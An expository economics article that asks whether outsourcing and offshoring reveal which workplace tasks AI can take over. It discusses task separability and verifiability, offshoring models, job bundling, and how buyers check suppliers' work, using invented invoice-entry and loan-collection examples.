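# Outsourcing and offshoring as evidence of which tasks AI can take over

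## What is the argument from outsourcing to automation?

Outsourcing means buying work from another firm or a freelancer instead of having one's own employees do it. Companies have long bought cleaning, payroll and programming this way, and the business process outsourcing industry runs call centres, claims handling and bookkeeping for client firms. Some economists and investors treat these purchases as evidence of which tasks AI could take over. If a company already gives a task to outsiders and accepts the results, they reason, it could probably give the same task to a machine.

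Outsourcing provides evidence about tasks rather than whole jobs. A task is one unit of work, such as reconciling a ledger, and a job is the set, or bundle, of tasks that an employer gives to one worker. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, uses accountancy to show why the difference matters. A firm can easily split off the recording of transactions, but an accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit that a bank will rely on, and carries the legal risk. As Garicano notes in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, US government statisticians expect the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6 percent over the decade to 2034, and the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5 percent. Outsourcing a firm's ledgers therefore provides evidence about ledger work but very little about accountants' jobs.

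Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A firm that buys a task from outside has separated that task from the rest of its work.
2. The firm accepts the result without watching anyone produce it.
3. An AI system can replace a person on a task only if the firm can hand the task over and can judge what comes back.
4. So AI is likelier to take over a task that firms buy from outside than a similar task that they keep in house.

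The argument depends on two properties of a task. Separability is how cheaply a firm can hand the task to someone else without harming the rest of the work. Verifiability is how cheaply and reliably the firm can check the quality of the finished work. A job title isn't enough to determine either property. Outsourcing is useful evidence because firms that outsource a task have already spent money on the assumption that it has both.

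The steps of the argument can fit some tasks better than others, as two invented examples show. In the first, a wholesaler receives a few hundred supplier invoices a week. Someone reads each one, types the supplier's name, the amount and the due date into the accounts system, and compares the amount with the original order. An outside firm can do this from scanned pages. Each record has a right answer, and the wholesaler can check it against the scan.

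In the second, a car-loan company takes a call from a borrower who cannot pay. The person who answers has to find out whether the trouble will last a month or a year, offer only what the law and the lender's policy allow, and settle on a plan the borrower will keep to. When the call ends, nobody knows whether it went well. Six months later the lender can see whether the borrower paid, but she may have defaulted even after a well-handled call because she never found another job.

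Firms outsource work whose results they can judge and work whose results they mostly cannot. *Unbundling the BPO* (Tan 2025), a survey of outsourced work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, lists data entry and invoice reconciliation among the industry's staples and also counts collection calls for car lenders as outsourced work. The argument therefore treats reconciliation and collection calls alike, although a wholesaler can judge the reconciliation it buys and a lender mostly cannot judge the calls. The argument's second step establishes only that firms accept the results, not that they can judge them.

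The claim about AI in the third step needs support from outside the history of outsourcing. On whether a task can be handed over, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model an AI that can either assist with one task in a job or do that task by itself while a person does the rest. The outcome depends on the cost of splitting the task from the job, so an AI may be very good at a task and still only assist. On whether the output can be judged, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation requires a machine to produce the output cheaply and a person to be able to verify it affordably. A review of earlier studies in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) found much the same properties without starting from outsourcing. AI exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up, tends to be high where people can break the work into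 explicit steps and check the output against rules or tests.

A person does not need to check every step that AI performs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which a person must check any AI step that stands alone, but only the last of several consecutive AI steps. In the invoice example, an AI could read the page, match it to the order and post the entry, and a clerk would check only the posted entry. How much a firm must check therefore depends on the neighbouring steps as well as on the task itself.

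The argument compares tasks that AI could do about equally well and predicts that the outsourced ones will be automated first. It doesn't imply that AI can do every outsourced task. Goldman Sachs hires a janitorial firm to clean its New York offices, and cleaning is easy to separate from banking and easy to inspect, but a language model can't physically clean an office.

The argument also draws on the tasks that firms keep in house. Serôdio argues in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that wage labour disappears only if AI solves the problems that made firms employ people instead of contracting with them. For instance, no contract can cover every contingency, and workers know more about their own effort than employers do. If a firm keeps a task in house because of problems like these, an AI supplier would face them too. But a firm may also keep its invoice clerks because it is small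 or has never asked for a quote. Outsourcing a task is therefore fairly good evidence that the firm can separate it, while keeping it in house is much weaker evidence that the firm can't.

### Outsourcing, offshoring and offshorability

Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, distinguish outsourcing from offshoring, terms that people often use interchangeably. Outsourcing moves work out of the company, whether at home or abroad, while offshoring moves work to another country, whether or not it leaves the company. Their examples cover three of the four possible combinations.

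| | Work stays in the country | Work moves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff do it | Ordinary in-house work | JP Morgan Chase analyses securities at its offices in India instead of in New York |
| Another company does it | Citigroup hires a US company to run a credit-card call centre in South Dakota | IBM moves a call centre to India and hires Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, to run it |

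The cases do not support the argument equally. A task that has moved both abroad and to another company is stronger evidence than one that has made only one of those moves. JP Morgan has shown that analysts in India can do their work far from their New York colleagues, but it still employs them and can train, promote and closely supervise them much as it could in New York. Citigroup has given up that control by using a supplier, but the supplier's staff share a country and a language with Citigroup's customers. IBM has moved work both abroad and to another company.

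Blinder and Krueger also distinguish offshoring, which is something a company does, from offshorability, which is a characteristic of a job. They call a job offshorable if its nature would allow someone to do it from abroad, even if nobody has moved it. By this definition, all textile manufacturing jobs that remain in the United States are offshorable, while taxi driving and surgery are not. Offshoring is observable, but it can still be hard to classify. They ask, for example, whether the toy company Mattel has offshored jobs if it opens a factory in China to supply American shops but closes none at home.

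Signed contracts are stronger evidence for the argument from outsourcing than offshorability scores are. A contract shows that a firm found the arrangement worth paying for, whereas a score records someone's judgement that it would work. Relying on judgement let economists rank the whole workforce by offshorability, but it also means their rankings could be wrong.

### From written rules to finished work

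The argument dates back at least to *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), by Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, economists at MIT and Harvard. They held that a computer could substitute for a person when a programmer could represent the information in a usable form and express the processing as rules. They then observed that the same tasks suit offshoring, because work that follows rules is easier to explain to a stranger and easier to monitor. For example, companies sent heavily scripted calls to call centres abroad and gave other calls to speech-recognition software. Basic tax returns likewise went to offshore accountants and to programs such as TurboTax.

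In that version, tasks can be offshored or automated because their rules can be written down, and offshoring neither causes automation nor comes before it. The link through rules has since weakened, because current AI systems learn from examples and do not need a programmer to write down the procedure. Levy and Murnane put writing a legal brief among the tasks whose rules nobody could articulate. Law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI's first drafts together, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account of interviews at American companies by the Chinese business site Huxiu. Only the part of the 2005 argument about explaining and monitoring still holds, because a firm must still say what it wants and be able to tell whether it got it.

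### Julien Bek's version

The best-known recent statement of the argument is *Services*, a March 2026 essay by Julien Bek, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Bek advised founders of AI companies to sell finished work instead of tools. A business might pay $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant to close the books, so a start-up that closes the books itself competes for the larger sum. He told founders to begin with work that customers already outsource, because those customers have accepted that outsiders can do it, have a budget for it, and are used to buying an outcome. He contrasts replacing one supplier with another, which he calls a "vendor swap", with replacing employees, which he calls a "reorg". One of his examples is Crosby, a start-up that drafts non-disclosure agreements, which most companies already send to outside lawyers.

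Bek has money at stake in this advice. Kahn (2026), in *Are services the new software?*, reported in Fortune that Bek wrote the essay partly to draw attention to start-ups Sequoia had backed. The podcast page 20VC's *Julien Bek* (2026) lists Rillet and Tacto among the companies he has worked with at Sequoia, and both appear in the essay, under accounting and procurement. He therefore has an incentive to expect outsourced work to change hands quickly. His reasons may still be good, and they are specific enough to examine.

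The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the buyer already purchases an outcome. Tan, who shares Bek's enthusiasm for the market, writes that most outsourcing companies bill for time and materials and add a markup of roughly 20 to 30 percent on the labour. Bek acknowledged to Kahn that some large companies ask for an hourly rate on their standard forms, so a supplier that charges another way may not pass the first screening. A lender that pays its call centre by the hour may have no agreed measure of a good call with a struggling borrower, and it would need one before it could pay an AI company per result.

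Bek's essay makes one claim about adoption and another about ability. He argues that customers will adopt AI more readily for outsourced work, because a customer will find it easier to switch suppliers than to reorganise its staff. He also argues that AI can already do most "intelligence" work, which follows rules, however complicated, but is less ready for "judgement", which takes taste and experience. He plots adoption and ability on separate axes, and his estimate of whether AI can do a task doesn't depend on whether anyone outsources it. He leaves management consulting, a huge market, mostly to people because the work is mostly judgement. He thinks AI suits procurement, even though large companies seldom negotiate seriously with their smaller suppliers and so have no outsourcing contract to replace.

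The claim that AI can "do" this work also needs a qualification. Bek calls these start-ups "autopilots", but he told Kahn that critics had misread the term. He meant it as in aviation, where a person monitors the system and handles the hardest parts. In insurance broking, he estimates about ten times the sales per human expert, so the work would still need some human labour, though much less.

Early reports from companies fit the claim about adoption well. Axios' *AI is already displacing these jobs* (2025) reports that MIT's Project NANDA found firms ending outsourcing contracts while keeping their own staff, and that some had cut $2 million to $10 million in outsourcing spending. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use its Claude models. According to Huxiu, nine companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer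 service and legal services, and two had abolished posts and laid people off because of automation. These are small numbers from one AI company's customers, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the sample for range, not to represent the economy.

The same pattern would appear even if AI were no better at outsourced tasks than at others. Ending a contract is quicker than abolishing posts, so a manager whose AI system could do either set of tasks would end the contract first. Two-thirds of the companies interviewed had also reduced hiring because of AI, which supports this explanation. Companies can reduce in-house work this way without reorganising, and the drop in hiring suggests that AI was taking on tasks inside these companies as well as outside them.

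To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the same task done in-house and outsourced, for example invoice entry by one wholesaler's own clerks and by another wholesaler's supplier. They would have to follow both for long enough that clerks had left and contracts had come up for renewal. If AI ended up doing the same share of the work at both, outsourcing would have predicted which tasks AI took over first, but not which tasks it could take over.

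## What makes a task separable from a job and from a firm?

The argument from outsourcing begins with the claim that when a firm buys a task from outside, it has separated that task from the rest of its work. The strength of this evidence depends on what had kept the task within the firm and within a particular job. Economists have long-standing explanations for why firms keep tasks in-house and why jobs combine several tasks. Both rest on coordination cost, which is the resources people use to explain work, hand it over and fit the pieces back together.

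### Why people do tasks together

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why companies exist when everyone could contract with everyone else. His answer, as the journalist Coy summarises it in *May Your Job Be Messy*, was that coordinating through markets is costly, so it is often cheaper to do the work inside one firm.

In the early English textile trade, for example, spinners and weavers worked at home on wool that merchants supplied, and earned a fixed sum for each piece. As Serôdio notes, these agreements could fix the amount of wool and the pay for each yard, but they couldn't spell out skills such as adjusting a new water frame, judging the fibre or training a beginner. Factories took over partly because people under one roof could teach each other by example what nobody could write into a contract. Factory owners then hired weavers to do work that merchants had long bought from outsiders.

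Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy applied similar reasoning to jobs in 1992. People gain by specialising more narrowly, but they then have to coordinate with more people, as Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report by staff of OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Becker and Murphy remarked that no historian specialises in just a few years of history. Luis Garicano likes to extend the example, Coy reports, to an expert on 13 May 1775. However deep that expert's knowledge, the effort of consulting the experts on 12 May and 14 May would far outweigh the benefit.

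The same calculation applies to the wholesaler's invoices. Suppose one clerk takes six minutes to read an invoice, type it in and match it to the order. Three specialists might need only five minutes in total, but each invoice changes hands twice. If a handover takes 40 seconds, the specialists need six minutes and 20 seconds, and the wholesaler keeps its one clerk. If better software cuts a handover to 20 seconds, the same tasks take the specialists five minutes and 40 seconds, and the wholesaler splits the job.

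### When a task moves abroad

Coordination cost can also decide which country a task ends up in. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg built the standard model of this choice in *Trading Tasks* (2006; published in the American Economic Review in 2008). In their model, production consists of many tasks, and the firm decides whether to have each one done at home or abroad. They begin with low-skilled work and number the tasks from 0 to 1, from the easiest to do at a distance to the hardest, so that 30 percent of the tasks are easier to move than task 0.3. They also define the tasks so that each takes the same amount of labour at home.

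The table gives their symbols with invented values for the wholesaler and the car-loan company, assuming that both pay the same wages.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage at home | $24 |
| w∗ | Hourly wage abroad | $6 |
| a | Hours of home labour that each task needs | Any number, because it cancels out |
| i | The task's place in the row | 0.1 for invoice entry, 0.6 for a call with a struggling borrower |
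| t(i) | How much extra labour task i needs when people do it from abroad | 1.5 + 5i |
| β | The general difficulty of working at a distance, the same for every task | 1 |
| I | The cut-off, where home and foreign costs are equal | To be worked out |

At home, a task costs w × a. Abroad, it takes a × β × t(i) hours, so it costs w∗ × a × β × t(i). The a appears on both sides and drops out, and the firm moves the task abroad if

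w > β t(i) w∗

Because t(i) rises along the row, there is one cut-off task for which the two costs are equal:

w = β t(I) w∗

With the invented numbers, 24 = (1.5 + 5I) × 6, which gives I = 0.5, so the firms move the easier half of the tasks abroad. Invoice entry has a t of 2, so it takes two hours abroad for every hour at home and costs $12 instead of $24. The call has a t of 4.5 and would cost $27 abroad, so it stays at home.

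The total saving is smaller than the gap in wages suggests, because the foreign workers need more hours. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg write the firm's labour cost, as a share of what it would pay to do everything at home, as

Ω(I) = 1 − I + [∫₀ᴵ t(i) di] / t(I)

Here 1 − I is the share of tasks that stay at home. The rest of the formula is the cost of the tasks done abroad, with the extra hours added up from the first task to the cut-off. In the example, the total is 0.5 + 1.375/4, or about 0.84, a saving of 16 percent.

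Now suppose that cheaper phone lines and better software reduce β from 1 to 0.8. The cut-off moves to 0.7, and the call to a borrower who can't pay goes abroad because it now costs 0.8 × 4.5 × $6 = $21.60 there, even though the conversation is as hard as it was before.

A move abroad therefore sets only an upper limit on how awkward a task is to hand over. At these wages, firms move any task that takes less than four times as many hours when done abroad, so a lender could buy its calls there and still save money despite a great deal of misunderstanding and repetition. AI may not leave as much room for waste. If a lender's home staff have to explain cases to an AI system and correct its mistakes, their time costs $24 an hour. One hour of this help for each hour of calls would wipe out the saving even if the AI were free.

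The model also takes t(i), the cost of moving task i, as given. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg suggest that a task might be costly to move because it is hard to describe with rules, because it matters that someone delivers it in person, or because the result is hard to send. They don't choose between these explanations because the model works without one. But the reason matters for predicting whether AI can take over a task. A task that stays at home because customers want to deal with someone in person poses a different problem for AI than one that stays because nobody can write down the rules.

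In a commentary on *The Rise of Offshoring*, Taylor, an economist who had served at the US Treasury, objected to the model's single β. He listed four low-skilled tasks, which were answering the telephone, entering data, filing documents and driving a minivan. A fast new scanner might let firms send filing abroad, but it would not make answering telephones from abroad cheaper. He suggested giving each task its own β(i), so that a new tool can change the order of the tasks as well as the cut-off. AI is probably more like the scanner than like a general fall in the cost of distance, since it is much better at some tasks than at others. If so, the order in which tasks went abroad is a poor guide to the order in which AI will take them, unless the same features make tasks easy both to offshore and to give to AI.

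Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg built the model to study wages, and their main result is that low-skilled workers can gain when some of their tasks move abroad. When β falls, firms save money on every task they had already moved, much as if their low-skilled workers at home had become more productive. Industries that use a lot of low-skilled labour expand and bid up its wage. Two other effects may outweigh this gain. The goods those workers make may get cheaper, and the workers whose tasks have moved need other work. Taylor pointed out that the gain depends on savings on tasks already abroad, which the scanner wouldn't produce. So even for offshoring, knowing which tasks have moved isn't enough to tell what happens to the people who did them.

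### Leaving the country but not the firm

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg assume that a task needs the same amount of foreign labour whether the company's own subsidiary or an independent supplier does it. They say they assume this for simplicity. Their cut-off therefore measures how separable a task is from a place, not from a firm.

*Task Offshoring and Organizational Form* (Li, 2009) models the choice between offshoring work to a company's own subsidiary and buying it from a local supplier. In the model, workers run into problems that they have to discuss with head office, which is easier within one multinational than between two companies. But head office can't watch its distant subsidiary closely, so it has to pay higher wages there to discourage slacking, while the owner of a local supplier can watch the workers in person. Companies should therefore keep work that needs a lot of communication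 in their own subsidiaries and buy the rest.

Li tested this on Chinese factories that processed goods for export between 1997 and 2007, treating the opening of special export zones as a fall in the cost of offshoring. In the industries that needed the most communication, lower costs were associated with an eight-percentage-point rise in the share of work done inside multinationals. In the industries that needed the least, the share didn't change significantly. The data don't record whether a factory and its buyer belong to the same company, so Li counted wholly foreign-owned factories as subsidiaries. The test covers only manufacturing, not office work.

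If the same holds for offices, JP Morgan may employ its analysts in India directly because their work needs a lot of communication with New York. A bank using AI has a similar choice. It can run an AI system on its own files under its own managers, much like a subsidiary, or buy finished analyses from a start-up, as it would from any supplier. Work that has only ever moved to subsidiaries may suit the in-house system but not the start-up.

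### When AI assists and when it takes a task

In the offshoring models, a firm can move any task as long as it pays the extra labour cost. Garicano and colleagues instead study the choice within a job between an AI that assists with a task and one that takes it over. Their model has only two tasks, and the AI is good at one of them.

Garicano calls the ability that AI needs to work alone the "autonomy threshold". He compares AI below the threshold to cruise control and AI above it to a self-driving car. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), the summary of a talk hosted at Princeton, reports his claim that the threshold is higher for messier work, which bundles more tasks and involves more relationships. An AI of a given ability might therefore work alone in one job and only assist in another.

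In an invented call to the car-loan company, the agent spends six minutes confirming who is calling, finding the account and reading out what the borrower owes, then another six working out a plan. At $24 an hour, the agent's time costs $4.80. If AI helps with the first part and halves the time it takes, the call lasts nine minutes and the cost falls to $3.60. If AI does the first part alone, the agent spends six minutes on the plan, plus however long it takes to find out what the borrower has already said. Leaving aside the price of the AI, splitting the call this way is cheaper only if catching up takes less than three minutes.

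Garicano and colleagues call a job a weak bundle if a firm can split it cheaply and a strong bundle if it can't. When AI takes over a task in a weak bundle, the job narrows, and the effect on employment depends on how much more customers buy as prices fall. In the simplest case, wages are the only cost and prices fall as far as costs do, so the hours that agents work equal what customers spend divided by the hourly wage. If the price of a call drops by 40 percent and customers buy enough extra calls to spend as much as before, hours stay the same. If customers buy hardly any more, which economists call inelastic demand, hours fall. In the model, AI starts to displace workers from weak bundles once demand is inelastic enough.

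Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* takes this to mean that weakly bundled jobs will begin to decline only after AI has become very productive. Some may decline sooner. A wholesaler only needs to enter the invoices it receives, so cheaper invoice entry won't create much new work for invoice clerks.

In a strong bundle, AI makes the person better at the job but doesn't replace them. Garicano and colleagues conclude that bundling protects both jobs and the workers' share of the revenue. In the call example, though, jobs seem to be only partly protected. AI cuts each call from twelve minutes to nine, so a lender whose borrowers call no more often needs a quarter fewer agents, even though a person still answers every call.

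Pay can rise while employment falls. In Silicon Continent, Garicano gives the example of travel agents, whose booking work moved to websites. Their employment is now more than 60 percent below its peak in the dot-com years, but average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano says the agents who stayed moved upmarket, charging planning fees and arranging personal itineraries. Some of the rise may only be due to lower-paid agents leaving.

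Coy reports that Garicano also describes the opposite outcome, in which AI takes the part of a job that needs real expertise, so more people can do what remains and their wages fall. Serôdio summarises research finding that removing inexpert tasks raises wages and shrinks employment, while removing expert tasks does the reverse. The loan agents would keep the harder, better-paid work if AI only read out balances, but if it chose the repayment plan, they would be left reading its decision aloud, which many more people could do. The effect would also vary between workers. In Freund and Mann's *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, the remaining tasks become more important when a machine takes one, so a worker's pay comes to depend on how good she is at the rest.

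### What ties tasks into a strong bundle

Silicon Continent gives three reasons why splitting a job can be expensive. The first is unpredictable demand. A lender could send borrowers who have mislaid a bill to a machine and those who have lost a job to a person, but it usually finds out which kind of borrower is calling halfway through the call.

The evidence for this comes from a leading Chinese customer service firm in Hangzhou, where Yanhui Wu, one of Garicano's co-authors, spent time. The firm had been using an AI model built for its field for two years, but it still needed human agents to notice what customers weren't saying outright and to avoid the kind of exchange that ends up on social media. A senior manager told Wu that separating those tasks from the routine ones would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", and that coordination would cost too much. In the invented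 call, two switches of two minutes each would be enough to stop the lender from splitting the call.

This is one manager's judgement about one firm, reported by economists whose theory it supports. It also holds only if the AI cannot handle the delicate parts of a call. An AI that could manage the whole call would not need to hand it to a person, so even a strong bundle would not protect workers' jobs.

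Many companies outsource customer service, which shows that whole calls can be separated from the rest of a business. The manager in the Hangzhou case was talking about separating the routine parts of a call from the delicate parts, and a contract for whole calls doesn't show that this can be done. Such a contract is useful evidence for a start-up whose AI can handle the entire call, but almost no evidence for one whose AI can handle only the first six minutes.

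The second reason a task can be hard to separate from a job is that doing one task can make a person better at another. For example, a radiologist can read a scan better after speaking to the patient. Similarly, a clerk who types in invoices every week may be the first to notice that a supplier has been gradually raising its prices, even though nobody would have listed that among her tasks. A wholesaler that outsources the typing could lose this warning without knowing it ever had it.

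Third, when several people or machines contribute to one result, it can be hard to tell who contributed what, a point Garicano takes from the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz. If an AI misstates a borrower's debt, and an agent bases a repayment plan on that figure, and the borrower defaults, the lender has to work out whose mistake it was. Banks, regulators and clients also want someone to hold responsible, which gives a firm a reason to leave the whole job with one person who signs for it.

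Invoice entry is easier to separate from a job because every invoice needs the same few steps and anyone can trace an error by looking at the scan. But unpredictable work isn't always safe from automation. Garicano's own counterexample, in Coy's account, is the front-desk receptionist. Every visitor wants something different, but the requests take little thought, so a kiosk may do. He also admits, according to Markus' Academy, that there is little good research on which bundles of tasks will survive.

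These three reasons assume that a person keeps part of the job and has to coordinate with the machine. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models teams made up entirely of AI systems, which may coordinate more easily than people do. In that model, a large enough coordination advantage can make up for lower skill at the tasks themselves. A strong bundle makes it expensive to replace one part of a job, but it may do much less to stop a firm from replacing the whole job at once.

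### When firms redraw the job

The discussion so far has covered whether AI can take over part of a fixed job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, asks why employers group particular tasks into one job. In his model, tasks run from the least to the most expert, and a job pays the wage for its most expert task. An employer who has an accountant type up receipts therefore pays accountants' wages for typing, but an employer who gives the typing to someone else pays for that person to work out what the accountant had already done. Firms draw the line between jobs where these two costs balance.

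Technology can make tasks easier or harder to separate from a job. Automation splits a job if the machine has standardised interfaces, so that its output fits into anybody's work. It can widen a job if only someone who knows the context can operate the machine. AI can also change how work is divided without automating anything, by helping people to catch up. If an AI summary cut the loan agent's catching-up time from four minutes to one, the lender could find it worthwhile to split the call, and might give both halves to people.

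Gans also finds that smooth technological change moves a lot of task content between jobs, while redrawing the boundaries saves very little. Near the balance point, the exact position of the line hardly affects a firm's costs. Two wholesalers with almost the same costs could therefore divide the work differently, one buying invoice entry and the other keeping its clerks, and the difference would be weak evidence about invoice entry. Similarly, at Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's cut-off, a firm is indifferent about where the task at I gets done. Outsourcing is better evidence for tasks that nearly every firm sends out than for tasks that some firms send out and similar firms keep in-house.

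Whether a step can be separated also depends on the steps next to it. Demirer and colleagues, in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, split production into small steps and let the firm decide how to group them into tasks and jobs. Handing work from one worker's job to another's takes time. As the first section explained, a person checks only the last of several consecutive AI steps, so the firm may give AI a step that a person does better.

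In the invoice example, suppose a clerk working by hand needs five minutes to read an invoice, two to match it to the order and five to post it, and that checking any single piece of AI work takes her three minutes. Considered alone, matching should stay with the clerk, because she can do it faster than she can check it. But if she does the matching, she also has to check the AI's reading before it and the AI's posting after it, for a total of eight minutes. If AI does all three steps, she checks only the posted entry, which takes three minutes. If the AI gets all three steps right only three times out of four and has to repeat them otherwise, her checking takes four minutes on average. So the wholesaler gives the matching to AI as well, even though the clerk can match an invoice faster than she can check the AI's match.

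Demirer and colleagues found that the steps AI performs in an occupation tend to come in consecutive blocks. They combined a US government database of what each occupation does with human ratings of which tasks AI could do and records of what people use Anthropic's models for. Where the steps that AI could do are scattered through an occupation, AI does a smaller share of them. The same kind of step is also more likely to go to AI in occupations where AI does the steps next to it. The main weakness is that a GPT model generated the order of the steps, and the researchers didn't observe actual workflows.

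Their model also distinguishes the short run, when jobs are fixed and AI only speeds up the work inside them, from the long run, when firms redesign jobs. Small improvements in AI may change nothing until one makes a new arrangement of jobs cheaper and the firm reorganises all at once. If so, early evidence about which tasks AI can take over could be misleading, because most firms are still fitting AI into jobs they designed without it.

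Some evidence suggests that buyers have begun to regroup work. Chin and colleagues found that AI-related job postings on Upwork list slightly more tasks on average than other postings. Even among postings with about the same number of tasks, the AI-related ones more often combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI. But clients with AI projects may have wanted unusual combinations anyway, so this comparison of different postings doesn't show that AI led anyone to redesign an existing job.

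Serôdio argues that AI is more likely to bring work into firms than to move it to outside suppliers, because a company has reason to keep AI's decisions under its own control, can share what it learns between its own sites, and can train AI on what it observes its employees doing. He accepts that better prediction could also make contracts more complete, which would favour outside suppliers.

The first premise of the argument from outsourcing therefore has to be narrower. A firm that buys invoice entry has found a way to separate that task from its other work that was worth paying for, given wages and tools at the time and how it had arranged the steps before and after. This is still useful to know, because the firm probably had to settle on a format for the records and write down what it wanted. It therefore already has something like the standardised interface that, in Gans's model, lets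 a machine split off a task.

But the AI that replaces the supplier may also take over steps the supplier never did. The wholesaler could take back the typing and have one system do both the typing and the matching. Its outsourcing would have been correct evidence that AI could take over the typing, but would not have shown that AI would also take over the matching because it came next. Anyone who uses outsourcing contracts to look for tasks that AI could take over should therefore also look at the in-house steps just before and after the outsourced ones.

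## How does a buyer check work done by people it cannot see?

A firm that hands over a task still has to decide whether to accept the result. Whether it can judge it depends on the task's verifiability, which covers three properties. Work is inspectable if the buyer can judge it by looking at it, contractible if a court or arbitrator could establish whether it met the agreed terms, and automatically checkable if a program can score it without a person.

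A shop owner who orders a logo can tell at a glance whether she likes it, but she would struggle to prove to an arbitrator that it fell short of the contract, and no program can make the judgment for her.

Whether a buyer can check a translation depends on which languages its staff read. A pump maker whose staff read German can inspect a German manual but not a Japanese one. If the Japanese version has "open the valve" where the original has "close the valve", an expert witness could prove the mistake in court, even though the buyer never noticed it. Clumsy prose would be harder to prove. A program could confirm that every part number is still there, but that is only a small part of the job.

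A client who asks a lawyer whether a merger would break competition law lacks the expertise to judge the answer by reading it. A court could establish that the lawyer overlooked a well-known ruling, but whether the opinion turns out to be right doesn't reliably show how careful the lawyer was. A computer program can't settle whether the advice was good either.

A buyer can sometimes check code without being able to read it. A shopkeeper who orders a program to calculate sales tax can have someone prepare 500 test purchases with the correct tax for each. A computer runs the tests in seconds, and the contract can make payment depend on passing them. But the tests cover only the purchases that somebody thought of, and passing them doesn't show that another programmer could modify the code next year.

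Invoice entry has all three properties. The wholesaler can compare a record with the scan, an arbitrator could do the same, and a program can compare the amount with the original order.

### Sampling, typing twice and planted items

Even so, checking every invoice can use up the whole saving from outsourcing. In the previous section's example, a clerk at home enters an invoice in six minutes, which costs $2.40, and a supplier abroad does it for $1.20. If the clerk at home needs three minutes to check each of the supplier's invoices, that adds $1.20 and brings the total back to $2.40.

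Buyers check samples of the work. Suppose the supplier gets 2 percent of invoices wrong and the wholesaler picks 150 at random from the 4,000 it receives in a quarter. The chance that all 150 are right is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, so the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. Checking it costs $180, compared with a saving of $4,800.

A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 2 percent. A sample with an error in it is less informative, because a supplier with a 1 percent error rate would also produce one about 78 percent of the time. To tell a 1 percent supplier from a 2 percent one, the wholesaler has to count errors. It would expect 1.5 errors from the first and 3 from the second, and chance variation can easily obscure that difference. Over four quarterly samples it would expect about 6 and 12, which are easier to tell apart.

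A buyer can check a sample of the work to learn the error rate and give the supplier a reason to keep it down. Sampling removes few of the errors. If 2 percent of 10,000 transactions are wrong, checking 12 percent of the transactions finds about 24 of the 200 errors.

Contracts often require the supplier to check random samples of its own work. Liu and Aron (2015), in *Organizational Control, Incentive Contracts, and Knowledge Transfer in Offshore Business Process Outsourcing*, studied 139 processes that firms had sent offshore. According to their online appendix, *A Note on Instrumental Variables*, the contracts set the share of finished work and work in progress that the supplier had to check at random. Suppliers that faced larger penalties or rewards tended to check more than the contract required. Some schemes also vary the sample size. *Innovative Quality Measurement System* describes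 one for outsourcing projects that adjusts the number of transactions audited according to past results.

A buyer that relies on a supplier's checks has to make sure the supplier does them. *Getting Offshoring Right* (Aron and Singh, 2005), an article for managers based on more than four years of research, describes a large American bank whose offshore processor had agreed to check 12 percent of transactions. Once the bank's representatives stopped monitoring it, the processor checked only 5 percent, and the bank bore the cost of the errors that got through.

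A buyer can also have two people type the same data and compare the results. If each typist independently gets 2 percent of 10,000 records wrong, both will be wrong on about four, and the comparison misses an error only if they make the same mistake. It flags roughly 4 percent of records for a third person to check. But typists working from the same smudged scan may both read a 7 as a 1. Typing twice also doubles the labour, so in the invoice example, each one would cost $2.40 abroad, as much as having the wholesaler's own clerk type it once.

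Duplicate work can also keep workers honest. *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013) models a firm that hires strangers online, can't see whether they made an effort, and can't fine them. In the paper's example, an auction website pays people to flag obscene images. Looking at an image takes time worth $0.02 and always gives the right answer. About 5 percent of the images are obscene, so a worker who marks every image acceptable without looking is right about 95 percent of the time.

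If the firm gives each image to two workers and pays them only when they agree, looking at the image raises a worker's chance of being paid by five percentage points. Looking takes $0.02 worth of effort, so it is worthwhile only if the wage is at least $0.02 / 0.05, or $0.40. With two workers, each image costs the firm $0.80, forty times the value of the time it takes to look at it.

The firm can do much better by handing out images in batches of ten and paying only if all ten answers match. A worker who never looks at the images then escapes detection with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Looking at all ten costs $0.20 of effort and raises the chance of being paid by 40 percentage points, so a wage of about $0.50 per batch is enough. With two workers per batch, the cost is just under $0.10 an image. Bohren and Kravitz show more generally that as batches grow, the firm can duplicate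 a smaller share of the work, and the extra cost of not seeing effort shrinks towards zero.

The scheme depends on the second worker looking at the images. If both workers mark everything acceptable, they always agree and both get paid. To guard against this, the firm slips in images it already knows to be obscene and catches anyone who marks them acceptable, whatever the other worker did. The firm needs a stock of images with known answers, and workers must not be able to tell which ones are planted.

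### Why no sample settles the borrower's call

All these methods need a right answer, or at least one that two careful people would agree on. Only parts of the car-loan company's call with a borrower who can't pay have such an answer. A reviewer who listens to the recording can tell whether the agent confirmed the caller's identity and read out the correct balance, but has no right answer to compare the repayment plan with.

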